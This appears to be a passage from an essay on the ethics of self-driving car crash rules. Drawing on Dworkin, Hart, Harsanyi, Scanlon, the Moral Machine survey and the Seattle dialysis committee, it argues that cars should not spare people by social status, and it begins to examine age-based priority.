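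### Dworkin's argument

The best-known explanation comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981). Dworkin describes rights as trumps: officials must respect them even if they correctly believe that the community as a whole would be better off otherwise. The essay is about censorship, but its reasoning also applies to cars. It assumes that governments should generally try to satisfy as many of people's preferences as possible, and then argues roughly as follows:

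1. Counting preferences is fair only if each person counts once. A strong preference may outweigh a weak one, but nobody's preferences may weigh more because of who they are.
2. Some preferences are external, which means that they concern what other people should get.
3. If officials count external preferences, people whom others look down on will get less and people whom others adore will get more, much as if the law had given them unequal weights.
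4. A count that includes external preferences is therefore unfair by its own standard.
5. Officials can rarely separate these preferences from the rest, so people need rights that shield them from the result.

Dworkin imagines a constitution that counts the preferences of one woman, Sarah, twice, which would be plainly unfair. He then imagines that the constitution counts everyone equally, but many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If officials try to satisfy that wish as well, Sarah will again get much more than she otherwise would.

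A utilitarian could reply that officials can take the disappointment of Sarah's admirers into account without agreeing with them. Dworkin answers that this is contradictory, and gives the example of a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied. A government that counts preferences because everyone is equal has to regard the Nazi's view as false and oppose it, so it cannot also work to satisfy his preference.

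The charge of contradiction may be too strong. Someone can consistently believe both that the Nazi is wrong and that his frustration is a small harm. The Sarah example is more convincing because it depends only on the fact that the neutral constitution and the biased one favour the same person.

Dworkin concludes that people have a right to political independence, meaning that nobody should have fewer goods or opportunities because others think they deserve less for who they are, or because others care less about them. Someone who would have a car save the executive rather than a homeless person may feel no contempt for homeless people and simply care more about executives. Dworkin's right also rules out counting that preference.

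Respondents to the Moral Machine chose between strangers. Unless they imagined themselves or their families in the accident, their answers expressed external preferences. Some had mixed motives, such as a respondent who assumed the executive had children to support. Dworkin would let officials act on mixed preferences when the people affected suffer no serious damage, for example when customers have to go to a special shop to buy pornography. Being hit by a car is serious damage, so mixed preferences could not justify a rule about whom to hit.

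The right does not prohibit every rule that puts a group at a disadvantage. Dworkin accepts that a government could restrict pornography if pornography significantly increased violent crime, since that argument does not depend on what anyone thinks of the people who read it. This suggests testing a rule for cars by asking whether the case for it would still hold if nobody had any opinion about what other people deserve.

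### A town of 100 people

Suppose a town has 90 housed residents and 10 homeless ones. Once a decade, a car's brakes fail and it has to hit one of two people, a random housed resident or a random homeless one. The town can choose between two rules. Under the housed-first rule, the car always spares the housed person. Under the equal rule, it ignores housing and is equally likely to hit either person.

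| | Housed-first rule | Equal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each housed resident | 0% | 0.56% |
| Risk to each homeless resident | 10% | 5% |
| Deaths per accident | 1 | 1 |

Homeless residents are in more danger even under the equal rule, because every accident of this kind involves one of only ten people.

If the town moves from the equal rule to the housed-first rule, each homeless resident's risk rises by 5 percentage points and each housed resident's risk falls by 0.56 points. Each homeless resident loses nine times as much as each housed resident gains, but there are nine times as many housed residents, so the total loss equals the total gain. If all residents want equally strongly to stay alive, their wishes for themselves balance exactly and give the town no reason to prefer either rule.

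Now suppose that 60 housed residents would slightly prefer that the homeless person die, and that the other 40 people in town have no view about anyone else. These preferences may be very weak compared with anyone's wish to live, but they decide the matter because everything else cancels out. The risk to each homeless resident doubles solely because of what their neighbours think of them.

A vote could produce the same result even if no voter is prejudiced. If all 100 residents care only about their own safety, the housed-first rule wins by 90 votes to 10. Each homeless voter has much more to lose than each housed voter has to gain, but their votes count equally. Weighting votes by how much each resident has at stake would produce a tie.

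The example also shows two limits of Dworkin's argument. The homeless residents need protection from their neighbours' self-interest as well as their opinions. And if officials ignore external preferences, they are left with a tie, which removes the argument for the housed-first rule but does not provide one for the equal rule.

One way to break the tie is to follow the legal theorist Robert Alexy, who argues in a chapter of the anthology *Rights* (1992) that an individual right takes priority over a collective good when the reasons on both sides are equally strong, or when it is doubtful which are stronger. His reason is that anyone who wants to set a right aside has to provide sufficient justification. The town has none for the housed-first rule, which saves no more people overall. But this argument helps only if the residents have a right to equal protection.

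### Hart's objections

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised an earlier version of Dworkin's argument in a 1979 essay that also appears in *Rights*. In that version, Dworkin had called counting external preferences a form of double counting. Hart pointed out that nobody's preference counts twice. If one resident wants a swimming pool and a neighbour who cannot swim supports the plan, each has one preference, and ignoring the neighbour's would be undercounting.

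Dworkin replies that preferences differ from votes. If someone uses their only vote to help Sarah, discarding that vote would cheat them, because they have no other vote to use for themselves. But if someone's additional preference about Sarah is ignored, all their other preferences still count in full. Likewise, if officials in the town ignore what a housed resident thinks of homeless people, that resident's own wish to live still counts as much as anyone else's.

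Hart also objects that a wish for equal treatment is itself an external preference. England legalised sexual relationships between men in 1967, and Hart suggests that the support of heterosexual liberals, who gained nothing from the change, may well have been decisive. If external preferences do not count, theirs should not have counted either. The same goes for the 84.7% of respondents in Bigman and Gray's second survey who wanted cars to ignore status. Presumably few of them were homeless, so most were saying how a car should treat other people. Someone who counts these answers but excludes the preference for sparing executives seems to be choosing the preferences they like.

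Dworkin replies by excluding both kinds from the calculation. People may campaign and vote for whatever they think is just, but they may not treat the popularity of their view as evidence that it is just. The liberals of the 1960s argued that the old law was wrong, not that many people disliked it. Dworkin adds that the case for reform would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had supported it, although reform would then have been impossible in practice.

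This answers Hart's objection, but it also means that defenders of Rule 9 cannot use the 84.7% to justify the rule while dismissing the Moral Machine's results as mere opinion. The figure suggests that the public would tolerate the rule, but the rule would not become wrong if the figure fell to 20%.

Hart also denies that losing to a majority is an insult. He says the message to the minority may simply be "You and your supporters are too few". They can argue their case and win next time, as the supporters of reform in England eventually did. Dworkin thinks the message depends on how the decision is justified. The minority has only lost a conflict of interests if the majority's safety is at stake, but if the decision can be justified only by counting the majority's disapproval, the minority suffers because others look down on it.

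Hart's message would give the town's homeless residents little comfort. Their numbers can grow only if more people lose their homes, and anyone the car kills can no longer vote. They could still try to persuade housed residents, but Hart himself acknowledges that prejudice can turn a majority into a bloc that no longer listens to a despised minority.

Hart would rather defend certain liberties directly. He argues that some are too precious to depend on what the majority wants, whether it acts from prejudice or self-interest. This handles the 90 to 10 vote better than Dworkin's argument does. However, Hart has in mind liberties such as free speech and worship, which everyone can enjoy at once. To apply to the town, his approach would also need an account of what the residents owe one another when they cannot all be safe.

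Hart also objects that Dworkin's rights would disappear along with the prejudices they guard against, so a more tolerant society would have fewer rights. Dworkin accepts that rights of this kind depend on the political theory and institutions around them. The objection does not matter much for a law on cars, because prejudices can return while a vehicle is still on the road, and the ban would do no harm in a town without prejudice.

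### Excluding malice

The economist Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) defends a preference-based utilitarian theory but excludes "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". In Harsanyi's view, our moral obligations to others come from goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but their hostile preferences are not counted in defining the common good.

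This approach avoids Hart's problem with the liberals, because a wish that other people be treated fairly is not antisocial. It would also exclude the preferences of residents who want homeless people to die because they despise them. But if the 60 residents in the example bear homeless people no ill will and just feel closer to people like themselves, their preferences would still count and would break the tie. Harsanyi's filter therefore protects homeless people from hatred but not from indifference, while Dworkin's protects them from both. Harsanyi concedes that utilitarians still need a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

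Harsanyi also distinguishes people's actual preferences from their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Counting only true preferences would remove some of the preference for executives, such as the part that rests on a mistaken belief about who has children.

For moral judgements, Harsanyi proposes that we choose as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Someone who did this in the town would have a 10% chance of being homeless and a 90% chance of being housed. Their overall risk of dying in the accident would be:

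Housed-first rule: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0% = 1%

Equal rule: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% ≈ 1%

Harsanyi's impartial chooser would be indifferent if considering risk alone. So someone can give everyone's interests equal weight and still not object to a rule that places the whole risk on ten people.

### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982) offers a test that gives grounds for objecting to letting a majority's preference decide who is spared. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. On the usual reading, this means comparing individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them up.

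In the town, a homeless resident can object that the housed-first rule raises their risk by 5 percentage points, while a housed resident can object that the equal rule raises theirs by 0.56 points. The homeless resident's increase is nine times as large, and the fact that 90 people share the housed resident's objection does not make it stronger. So the housed residents cannot reasonably reject the equal rule, even though they would win a vote against it. They also cannot argue that their lives are worth more, because a homeless person has no reason to accept that premise.

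The argument depends on judging the rules before the accident. Afterwards, one person is dead, and a housed victim has lost as much as a homeless one would have. Scanlon's test favours the equal rule only if we compare the risks people face in advance, or count the reason for choosing the victim as an additional complaint.

A homeless resident might even reject the equal rule, since their risk is still nine times that of a housed resident. The town could give everyone the same 1% risk by having the car hit the housed person nine times out of ten. But the car would then have to identify who was homeless, and housed people could complain that it was targeting them. Rule 9 favours equal treatment in the accident over equal risk across the population. This is a defensible way to understand equality, but not the only one.

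Scanlon's approach also has a well-known difficulty with numbers. If different people's objections cannot be added together, it is unclear why a car should hit one person instead of five. Scanlon later argued that extra lives can break a tie between equally strong claims. A person's status does not seem able to break a tie in the same way, but some people think that a child has a stronger claim than an elderly person, and that view does not rest on contempt.

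### Public reason

Utilitarians and followers of Scanlon will continue to disagree, but a law has to apply to both. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) therefore applies John Rawls's idea of public reason to self-driving cars. Rawls held that people in a free society will always have different but reasonable religious and moral outlooks. He argued that laws affecting basic rights should rest on commitments that all reasonable citizens share, though perhaps for different reasons.

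Brändle and Schmidt describe how a society could work out such a justification. It would first establish which commitments people share, which is partly a job for sociologists. It would then collect all the commitments relevant to the issue, including those that emerge only in thought experiments. Where commitments conflict, people would adjust them, treating none as beyond revision. Finally, they would adopt the system that is most plausible overall.

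Brändle and Schmidt warn that the choices of most Moral Machine participants are not enough to legitimise a political decision. These choices have to be weighed against other shared values, such as those behind existing law. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) similarly argue in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that such preferences should not directly determine policy, but that policymakers should not disregard them either.

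Brändle and Schmidt give two main reasons for wanting more than a majority. First, a compromise between political forces lasts only until the balance of power changes, whereas citizens have their own reasons to uphold a law that fits their sense of justice. Second, citizens govern themselves only if they can see the law as one they would adopt on reflection. The homeless residents could hardly see the housed-first rule that way.

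Public reason fairly clearly rules out sparing people by status, because the claim that housed people's lives are worth more conflicts with the equal basic rights on which liberal democracies rest. German courts reach a similar result from human dignity. The answer is less clear for features on which reasonable people disagree.

The main weakness of public reason is its reliance on the word "reasonable". If nearly everyone in a society despised homeless people, its shared commitments might include that contempt. Defenders of public reason can reply that people who deny others' equal standing are not reasonable. This reply is plausible, but it assumes equality from the start, so they cannot use public reason to persuade someone who rejects equality.

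People in a society may also agree on too little to settle the matter. Brändle and Schmidt suggest that the society could then hold automated cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. They find this unsatisfying, partly because software could follow better rules than people can. This approach would also leave open which of two pedestrians to spare.

### Fear and stigma

A utilitarian who is skeptical of rights can still support equal treatment because of its effects. Harsanyi argues that we should judge a moral rule by what would happen if people generally followed it and everyone knew about it. If people could break a promise whenever doing so was slightly better overall, nobody could rely on promises, and everyone would feel less secure. He concludes that society does better with stable rights that give way only in very rare cases.

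The housed-first rule would have similar effects. Homeless residents would know that cars were programmed to hit them first, and some might avoid busy roads even when they needed to reach a clinic. Others would try to look as if they had a home. Housed people who dressed shabbily would also have reason to change their clothes, and cars would become less accurate at telling the groups apart.

Fear alone is not necessarily a reason to prefer the equal rule. If people's fear is proportional to their risk, the homeless residents' additional fear under the housed-first rule will equal the housed residents' relief. But if people do not worry about risks below 1%, for example, the housed residents would feel safe under either rule. The housed-first rule would then relieve nobody, while doubling a risk that homeless residents do worry about. People also probably find it worse to be a car's designated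 victim than to face an equal risk by chance.

Stigma is a more reliable reason because only one group bears it. If the town approved the housed-first rule, it would officially declare that homeless people's lives matter less, which might influence landlords, employers and the police. Brändle and Schmidt observe that a utilitarian could accept a political duty not to treat people as objects, on the grounds that including it in the law produces the best results overall, even if not in every case.

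The utilitarian case for equal treatment would fail under several conditions. A secret rule would cause neither fear nor stigma. Harsanyi assumes that everyone knows the rules, but a car may learn to favour some people without even its manufacturer knowing. If accidents in which a car must choose whom to spare were extremely rare, people might not think about them at all. Fear could also count against equal treatment, for example if parents were terrified of cars that gave children no priority. And a distinction could save enough lives to outweigh the distress it caused.

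Dworkin, writing about free speech, complains that arguments of this type give "contingent reasons for convictions that we do not hold contingently". His point applies here too. If a study found that homeless people were not bothered by the housed-first rule, most opponents of the rule would still object to it. Fear and stigma strengthen the case for equal treatment, but they probably do not explain why people believe in it.

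### What equal treatment costs

Respecting rights can allow harm. If the police may never torture a suspect, they might fail to find a bomb in time. Ignoring personal features usually has no such drawback. When a car must hit one of two people and either would certainly die, choosing by status would change who dies but wouldn't reduce the number of deaths.

Equal treatment can even save lives. If a car must hit either three homeless people or two executives, a program that ignores status can hit the two, while one that gives status enough weight will kill the three. An impartial car could also choose at random whom to save, so lives lost because a car always stays on course don't result from equal treatment.

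Ignoring a personal feature leads to more deaths when that feature predicts who will survive. Suppose that one pedestrian would die in 80% of collisions and another in 40%, and that the car can distinguish them only by a personal feature. In 100 such accidents, a car that chose at random would kill about 60 people, while one that always hit the more robust person would kill about 40. Ignoring the feature would therefore result in about 20 more deaths.

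Errors reduce this figure considerably. If the car identified the more robust person correctly only 70% of the time, it would kill about 52 people:

100 × (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80%) = 52

Ignoring the feature would then cost 8 lives, less than half as many as with perfect identification.

More people may also die if someone killed in the crash would have gone on to save others. This could happen if the only surgeon in a remote town were killed after an earthquake, but in a city with many surgeons, colleagues would normally take over. Finally, someone who counts years of life instead of lives will see a greater loss when a car hits a younger person than an older one.

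Dworkin's right does not prohibit a car from using a personal feature to save more lives, because that justification does not depend on what anyone thinks of the people involved. Rule 9 is stricter, but its defenders could use another of Dworkin's arguments. He accepts that a society might forbid even a legitimate judgement as a precaution, because officials may use it to hide an illegitimate one. This is a good reason to stop manufacturers from estimating people's "contribution to society", which could easily be a cover for favouring the rich, but a weaker reason to ignore survival chances, which researchers can check against crash data.

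### Whether the right has a threshold

A right has a threshold if it is overridden once respecting it would have bad enough consequences. The philosopher Alan Gewirth, in an essay in *Rights*, defines an absolute right as one that nothing can override in any circumstances. He argues that all innocent people have an absolute right not to be the intended victims of a homicidal project. He excludes sudden emergencies, such as when a trolley's brakes fail and its driver must kill either one person or five.

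Gewirth's absolute right does not clearly cover the case of an automated car, which could fall on either side of this line. The accident is a sudden emergency, but the manufacturer wrote or trained the software long before. A program that steers at homeless people looks more like a deliberate design against them than a driver's split-second decision does. But the manufacturer does not want anyone to die and would be happy if the program never ran.

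On Alexy's account of weighing, which is more useful here, the more severely a measure interferes with a right, the more important its benefits have to be. Before weighing, German constitutional lawyers ask whether the measure achieves its aim and whether a milder one would work equally well. If the aim is to save lives, choosing by status normally fails the first test because it saves none. The right not to be hit because of one's status can therefore be treated as absolute in ordinary accidents without deciding where a threshold would lie.

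For features that predict survival, the measure would achieve its aim, so the threshold matters. Whether the threshold is met depends largely on whether one looks at single accidents or at the rule as a whole. In the example with perfect identification, ignoring the feature leads to an average of 0.2 additional deaths per accident, which is far from a catastrophe. With 50 such accidents a year, it would lead to ten additional deaths a year. Legislators choose rules for all accidents, so it would be odd for them to ignore the total.

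They would also have to consider who benefits. With 50 accidents a year, cars that chose at random would kill about 20 frail people and 10 robust ones, while cars that used the feature would kill no frail people and 20 robust ones. Using the feature would save ten lives a year overall, but ten more robust people would die. People may all have reason to accept this if everyone is robust for part of their life and frail later, but anyone who stayed in the robust group for life would bear a greater risk and get nothing in return.

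A threshold therefore seems reasonable for features that predict survival, provided that using them would save many lives and the evidence for this is strong. Neither condition is likely to be met soon. In a country with few driverless vehicles, accidents that leave a car with such a choice are presumably much rarer than 50 a year, and the car would have to estimate a stranger's chance of survival from a moment's sensor data.

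## Social status: executives and homeless people

Sparing an executive instead of a homeless person normally saves no additional lives. But "status" can mean several things, and one of them, a person's contribution to others, could occasionally affect how many people die.

### Rank, contribution and desert

Rank is a person's position in society, including their wealth. Contribution is what other people would lose if that person died. Desert is what someone has earned by behaving well or badly. An heir who has never worked may contribute much less than a badly paid paramedic, despite having a higher rank. An executive who has defrauded pensioners also has high rank but deserves a prison sentence.

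The Moral Machine cannot show which of these its respondents had in mind. Awad and colleagues provided icons and optional written descriptions, but neither indicated how a homeless person had lost their home or whether an executive ran a hospital or a casino.

Respondents in very unequal countries, such as Colombia (Fortune, 2018), were more inclined to sacrifice the homeless person. They may have been reacting to rank, but they might also have assumed that homeless people contribute less. Respondents spared the criminal less often than the dog, so some clearly considered what that character deserved. Some may have judged homeless people in the same way, though less harshly.

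A better survey would vary the three separately, for example by setting the idle heir against the paramedic. Respondents who saved the heir would be reacting to rank. It should also include an option to ignore status, since most people choose that when they can.

### How people see homeless people

In a pretest for *Perspective-Taking Increases Willingness to Engage in Intergroup Contact*, 14 participants reported that people stereotype the homeless as aggressive, dirty, disruptive, lazy, needy and sickly. Calling someone lazy or aggressive is a judgement about what they deserve, but being needy or sickly would usually be a reason to help them. The participants may not have shared this stereotype.

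The best-known experiment is by Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*. They started from a theory that people judge social groups by warmth (whether the group means well) and competence (whether it can act on its intentions), and that each combination produces a typical emotion. Ten Princeton undergraduates in a brain scanner viewed 48 photographs of people from eight groups, for six seconds each. After each photograph they chose the emotion they felt most. Random choices would have matched the theory's predictions 25% of the time.

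| Stereotype | Groups in the photographs | Predicted emotion | How often participants chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Middle-class Americans, Olympic athletes | Pride | 70% |
| Competent but not warm | Rich people, business professionals | Envy | 52% |
| Warm but not competent | Elderly people, disabled people | Pity | 83% |
| Neither | Homeless people, drug addicts | Disgust | 64% |

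The medial prefrontal cortex, which is usually active when people think about other people, responded significantly to every category except homeless people and drug addicts. Disgusting objects such as vomit did not activate it either when twelve other students looked at them. Harris and Fiske concluded that people may see the most despised groups as less than human.

The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Before the scans, 254 students rated 80 photographs, and Harris and Fiske kept only those that reliably produced the predicted emotion. They would have dropped a photograph of a homeless person that mainly aroused pity, so the 64% does not measure how people usually react to homeless people. They also did not report separate results for homeless people and drug addicts.

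The response to homeless people and drug addicts was also weak rather than absent. In the small area that the other three categories all activated, its highest t value, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, was 2.79. With ten participants, this misses the study's significance threshold of 0.01 but would pass the more common 0.05.

The basic result has held up so far. According to *Denying Humanity* (Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues, 2018), Anne Krendl independently replicated it in 2016 with groups such as homeless people and businessmen, and no failed replication appears to have been published. A later review, *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, still cites the reduced response.

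The meaning of this result is less certain. Bruneau and colleagues scanned 24 adults from the Boston area while they rated ten groups on scales from 0 to 20. Homeless people scored 15.8 for how "evolved" they were, surgeons 18.4 and rats 4.0. The gap in liking was wider, at 10.0 for homeless people and 14.4 for surgeons. Activity in a region close to the one Harris and Fiske had identified rose with how similar participants felt to a group, not with how human they considered it. This link appeared only at a lenient statistical threshold, but it suggests that the students in the earlier experiment may simply have seen homeless people as unlike themselves.

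Enock and Over (2022) also challenge the idea that people subtly dehumanise outgroups by denying them human emotions. Their title, *Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions*, indicates that they think people are less willing to help those they see as having antisocial emotions. If this applies to homeless people, some respondents may have spared the executive because they expected the homeless person to be hostile, a reason closer to a judgement about what someone deserves.

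None of these researchers asked participants whom a car should hit, but their results make it less likely that respondents spared executives out of admiration for what executives do. Participants tended to see business professionals as competent but cold, and the preference for sparing executives may come as much from a low opinion of homeless people as from a high opinion of executives. Preferences of this kind are also the external preferences that Dworkin would exclude.

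### The Seattle dialysis committee

In the 1960s a committee in Seattle openly weighed people's social worth when deciding who would live. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) traces the committee's origins to March 1960, when a team led by the kidney specialist Belding Scribner first used a Teflon tube that stayed in a patient's arm. The tube let doctors connect the same patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly, so permanent kidney failure was no longer always fatal. But the dialysis centre that opened in January 1962 had only three machines, enough for about nine patients.

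The local medical society appointed seven unpaid and anonymous volunteers to choose among the candidates whom doctors considered medically suitable. They were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962) described their work in *Life* magazine. On the doctors' advice, they rejected children and anyone over 45. They also excluded people from outside Washington State, because its taxpayers had helped fund the research. In choosing among the remaining candidates, they considered each person's:

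- age, sex, marital status and number of dependants
- income and net worth
- emotional stability, especially the ability to cope with treatment
- education, occupation, past performance and future potential
- references.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates: a chemist, an accountant, a housewife, an aircraft worker with six children and a small businessman with three. One member pointed out that the chemist and the accountant had the best education and so perhaps the most to offer society. The surgeon was impressed that the businessman was active in his church. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. The committee chose the aircraft worker and the businessman.

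The committee rejected the chemist and the accountant even though they seemed to have the greatest potential. According to Sanford, the banker had suggested ruling them out because they had provided for their families, so their deaths would not burden society. Alexander joked that a candidate should father many children, throw away all his money and fall ill when there was little competition. The committee never settled whether to save the people who could contribute most or those whose deaths would burden others most.

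The members had doubts too. The lawyer believed in principle that contribution to society should be the deciding factor, but was not sure that a great symphony would outweigh the needs of a woman with six children. The labour leader said that a man's job, education and wealth meant nothing, but took religion as a sign of character. At their first meeting, the members seriously discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon was almost ready to vote for it.

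David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier attacked the committee in a 1967 law review article. Sanford reports that they accused it of measuring people by a "middle-class suburban value system" that would count against creative nonconformists. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They accepted that doctors might need wide discretion while dialysis was experimental, but thought that an established treatment required a fair and transparent procedure. They did not know which criterion was best and found none of the alternatives they examined perfect, but they preferred any of them to comparing candidates' social worth case by case.

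By 1971, state funding, private insurance and donations covered every medically suitable patient whom doctors referred to the centre, so the committee stopped selecting patients. In October 1972, President Nixon signed a law that extended Medicare, the public health insurance programme, to most Americans with permanent kidney failure. By 2007, the kidney programme had 437,000 patients and cost $23.9 billion a year.

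The end of the practice therefore does not prove that the critics were right, but the committee's difficulties are a warning for anyone who wants a car to judge social worth. A car would have only a moment's camera footage to go on. The committee's members had written case histories, doctors to consult and about an hour and a half for the meeting that Alexander describes. Even so, the state official complained that they were deciding on "a virtually intuitive basis" and wanted a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist to investigate candidates.

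Judging people by social worth is also harder to defend on the road than it was for the committee. The committee's lawyer observed that the rejected patients would have died with or without the committee, but a homeless person on the other side of the road might have been safe until the car swerved to spare an executive.

### The surgeon who will save others

Contribution is the most promising reason for considering status, and a surgeon is a better example than an executive. The argument could run as follows:

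1. If not everyone can survive, it is better that fewer people die, other things being equal.
2. Deaths that result later count as much as deaths in the accident itself.
3. If this surgeon dies, patients will die whom nobody else could save.
4. The car can recognise the surgeon and has good evidence about those patients.
5. Preventing several deaths is important enough to deny the other pedestrian an equal chance.

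If all five premises are true, the car should spare the surgeon. This does not mean that the surgeon's life is worth more. The same argument would apply to a homeless person who was the only available donor for several patients who needed transplants.

The philosopher Frances Kamm's distinction between relevant and irrelevant benefits helps test the last premise. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them would also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm argues that the sore throat should not affect the choice, because curing it is too small a benefit to justify depriving a dying person of an equal chance to live. Saving a third person's life would be relevant, because that person has as much at stake as the other two.

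By this standard, saving the surgeon's patients is a large enough benefit to matter. One could object that the patients are not in front of the car. Sparing five pedestrians instead of one benefits each of the five directly, while the patients benefit only because the surgeon is useful to them. The other pedestrian could complain of being killed for being less useful.

This complaint has some force, but if the surgeon is on the way to three people who will certainly die without an operation that day, it seems wrong to ignore them only because they are in a different building. The argument for counting patients weakens as they become more hypothetical. A surgeon may save 50 people a year, but if colleagues would save 49 of them anyway, the surgeon's death leads to only one more patient death a year.

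Cars probably can't recognise an irreplaceable surgeon for now, and even an excellent detector would make many mistakes. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is such a surgeon, and a car correctly classifies 99% of these surgeons and 99% of everyone else. Among 100,000 pedestrians, it would correctly identify 99 surgeons and mistake 999 other people for them. When it identified someone as an irreplaceable surgeon, it would be right only about 9% of the time.

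### Health workers in a pandemic

In 2009, an ethics subcommittee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drafted guidance on who should get a ventilator if a severe flu pandemic caused a shortage. According to Sanford, its members drew on the "public firestorm" over the Seattle committee and rejected judging people by their overall worth to society.

The subcommittee did not entirely reject priority for people essential to the pandemic response, such as health workers. The rationale, often called instrumental value or the multiplier effect, is that saving one such person may save many others. The subcommittee called this idea "highly controversial" and required good evidence that such priority was necessary and would work.

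That evidence is easier to find for vaccines than for ventilators. A vaccinated nurse can keep working, while a nurse who needs a ventilator may not recover in time to help anyone. Health workers were among the first people in the US to be offered Covid vaccines in December 2020. They were also more exposed to the virus than most people, so their priority did not depend only on their usefulness.

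Priority of this kind differs from a preference for high status because it depends on a particular job in a particular emergency, and it may cover a hospital cleaner as well as a surgeon. An employer can confirm the person's job, and planners can publish the rule in advance and withdraw it when the shortage ends. A car that guessed people's jobs from their clothes would have none of these advantages.

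### Why the argument fails for executives

An executive's death rarely causes anyone else to die. Companies regularly replace executives and can usually find people who want the job. Others are more likely to lose money or convenience, for example through a lower share price or a delayed merger. On Kamm's view, such losses are irrelevant when someone's life is at stake.

Someone who favors sparing executives could reply that small benefits add up. If a company would collapse without its founder, thousands of employees might lose their jobs. A utilitarian would have to take this seriously, while someone who agrees with Kamm could deny that any number of lost jobs outweighs a person's equal claim to survive. But even the utilitarian would need to know that this company would collapse and that its competitors would not hire the staff, and the label "executive" is not evidence of either.

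A manager might occasionally be as hard to replace as a surgeon, for example if nobody else knew how to restart a town's water plant after a flood. But the manager's claim to be spared would rest on that knowledge, and a technician who had it would have an equal claim. A policy of sparing people according to their contribution would often favour paramedics and electricians over executives, so it cannot justify the survey's preference for executives.

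### Whether governments already value lives by income

An economist might object that public policy already puts a higher value on richer people's lives. Courts often award more compensation for the death of a high earner. The US government's fund for victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks took lost earnings into account, and its awards for deaths ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million.

Compensation mainly replaces what a family has lost. If an executive earned ten times as much as a cleaner, the executive's children may lose ten times as much financial support. That does not mean a rescuer should have saved the executive first. Unequal awards are controversial even as compensation. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, later argued for paying every family the same amount.

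Economists use estimates of what people will pay for safety to calculate the value of a statistical life, which regulators compare with the cost of a safety measure. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, which makes the value of a statistical life $10 million. Richer people can afford to pay more, so calculating the value separately for each income group would give higher values for the rich.

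Regulators commonly avoid this result by using one figure for everyone. The US Department of Transportation has applied a single national value to every prevented death, regardless of the victim's age or income. Income still matters to some extent, because rich countries tend to use higher figures than poor ones. But within a country, a regulator deciding whether to require better brakes does not usually value an executive's life more than a homeless person's.

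The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for letting the figure vary. If poor people have to pay for a safety measure themselves, a high uniform figure may force them to spend money on safety that they would rather spend on food or rent. This is a serious argument about who should pay for safety, but it does not justify sparing the executive. A car that steers towards homeless people moves the executive's risk onto them without saving them money or giving them anything else in return.

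Using willingness to pay to decide how a car steers would also have absurd results. Suppose that an executive would pay $500 for the 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk, and a homeless person could pay only $10. The value of a statistical life would then be $50 million for the executive and $1 million for the homeless person. A car that minimised the total loss in dollars would kill 49 homeless people to save one executive.

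### Whether any reading of status survives

Social status is not a reason for a self-driving car to spare one person over another. An executive's wealth or position does not make death a smaller loss to a homeless person, and wanting the executive to survive is only a preference about what happens to other people.

What people deserve does not justify sparing executives over homeless people either. Being homeless is not an offence, and people can lose their homes through illness, eviction or violence as well as through their own mistakes. Few people think anyone deserves to die for being lazy, and even when someone has done something wrong, deciding what they deserve takes evidence and a hearing.

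A person's contribution to others might still be a reason to spare them in rare cases where their death would clearly cause other deaths. But those cases depend on facts that a car cannot detect, and they have little to do with status. The German ban would almost certainly rule out favoring even the surgeon. This probably does very little harm, and governments have better ways to protect people whose work is urgent. For example, sirens and the right of way help ambulances reach patients without anyone programming cars to hit other people instead.

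## Age: children and elderly people

Killing a pensioner instead of a child saves no additional lives, and Rule 9 forbids programming a car to do so, just as it forbids programming one to spare executives. But far more people disagree with the rule when the choice involves a child. The Moral Machine's AMCE for age was 0.49, and in later surveys, such as Bigman and Gray's, many respondents wanted cars to save the young even when they could choose equal treatment.

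An 80-year-old may sincerely want a car to hit her rather than a child, so a preference for sparing children need not rest on contempt for elderly people. Dworkin's objection to external preferences may not apply either, because a child who dies loses decades that a pensioner has already had, regardless of what anyone thinks of either person.

Defenders of the preference for sparing the young give four reasons: a child has more years ahead, an elderly person has already lived many years, everyone is young before they are old, and adults owe children special care. All four favour an 8-year-old over an 80-year-old, but they often conflict in other cases.

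### Years of life ahead

If people usually live to 80, a car that kills a 10-year-old takes away 70 expected years of life, while one that kills a 70-year-old takes away 10. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that living more years is valuable, so saving more years also seems valuable.

This reasoning is harder to accept when the groups differ in size. Six 70-year-olds have 60 years left between them, so a car that maximised years of life would kill all six to save one 10-year-old. In *The Value of Life*, the philosopher John Harris (1985) gives a less extreme example. If everyone lives to 70, saving one 15-year-old gains 55 years and saving two 45-year-olds gains only 50, yet Harris finds it invidious to sacrifice two middle-aged people for one teenager. Adding up years can also favour tiny benefits to many people over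 larger benefits to fewer people. A drug that gave 121,000 people one extra month would rank above a drug that gave 1,000 people ten extra years, because the totals are 121,000 and 120,000 months.

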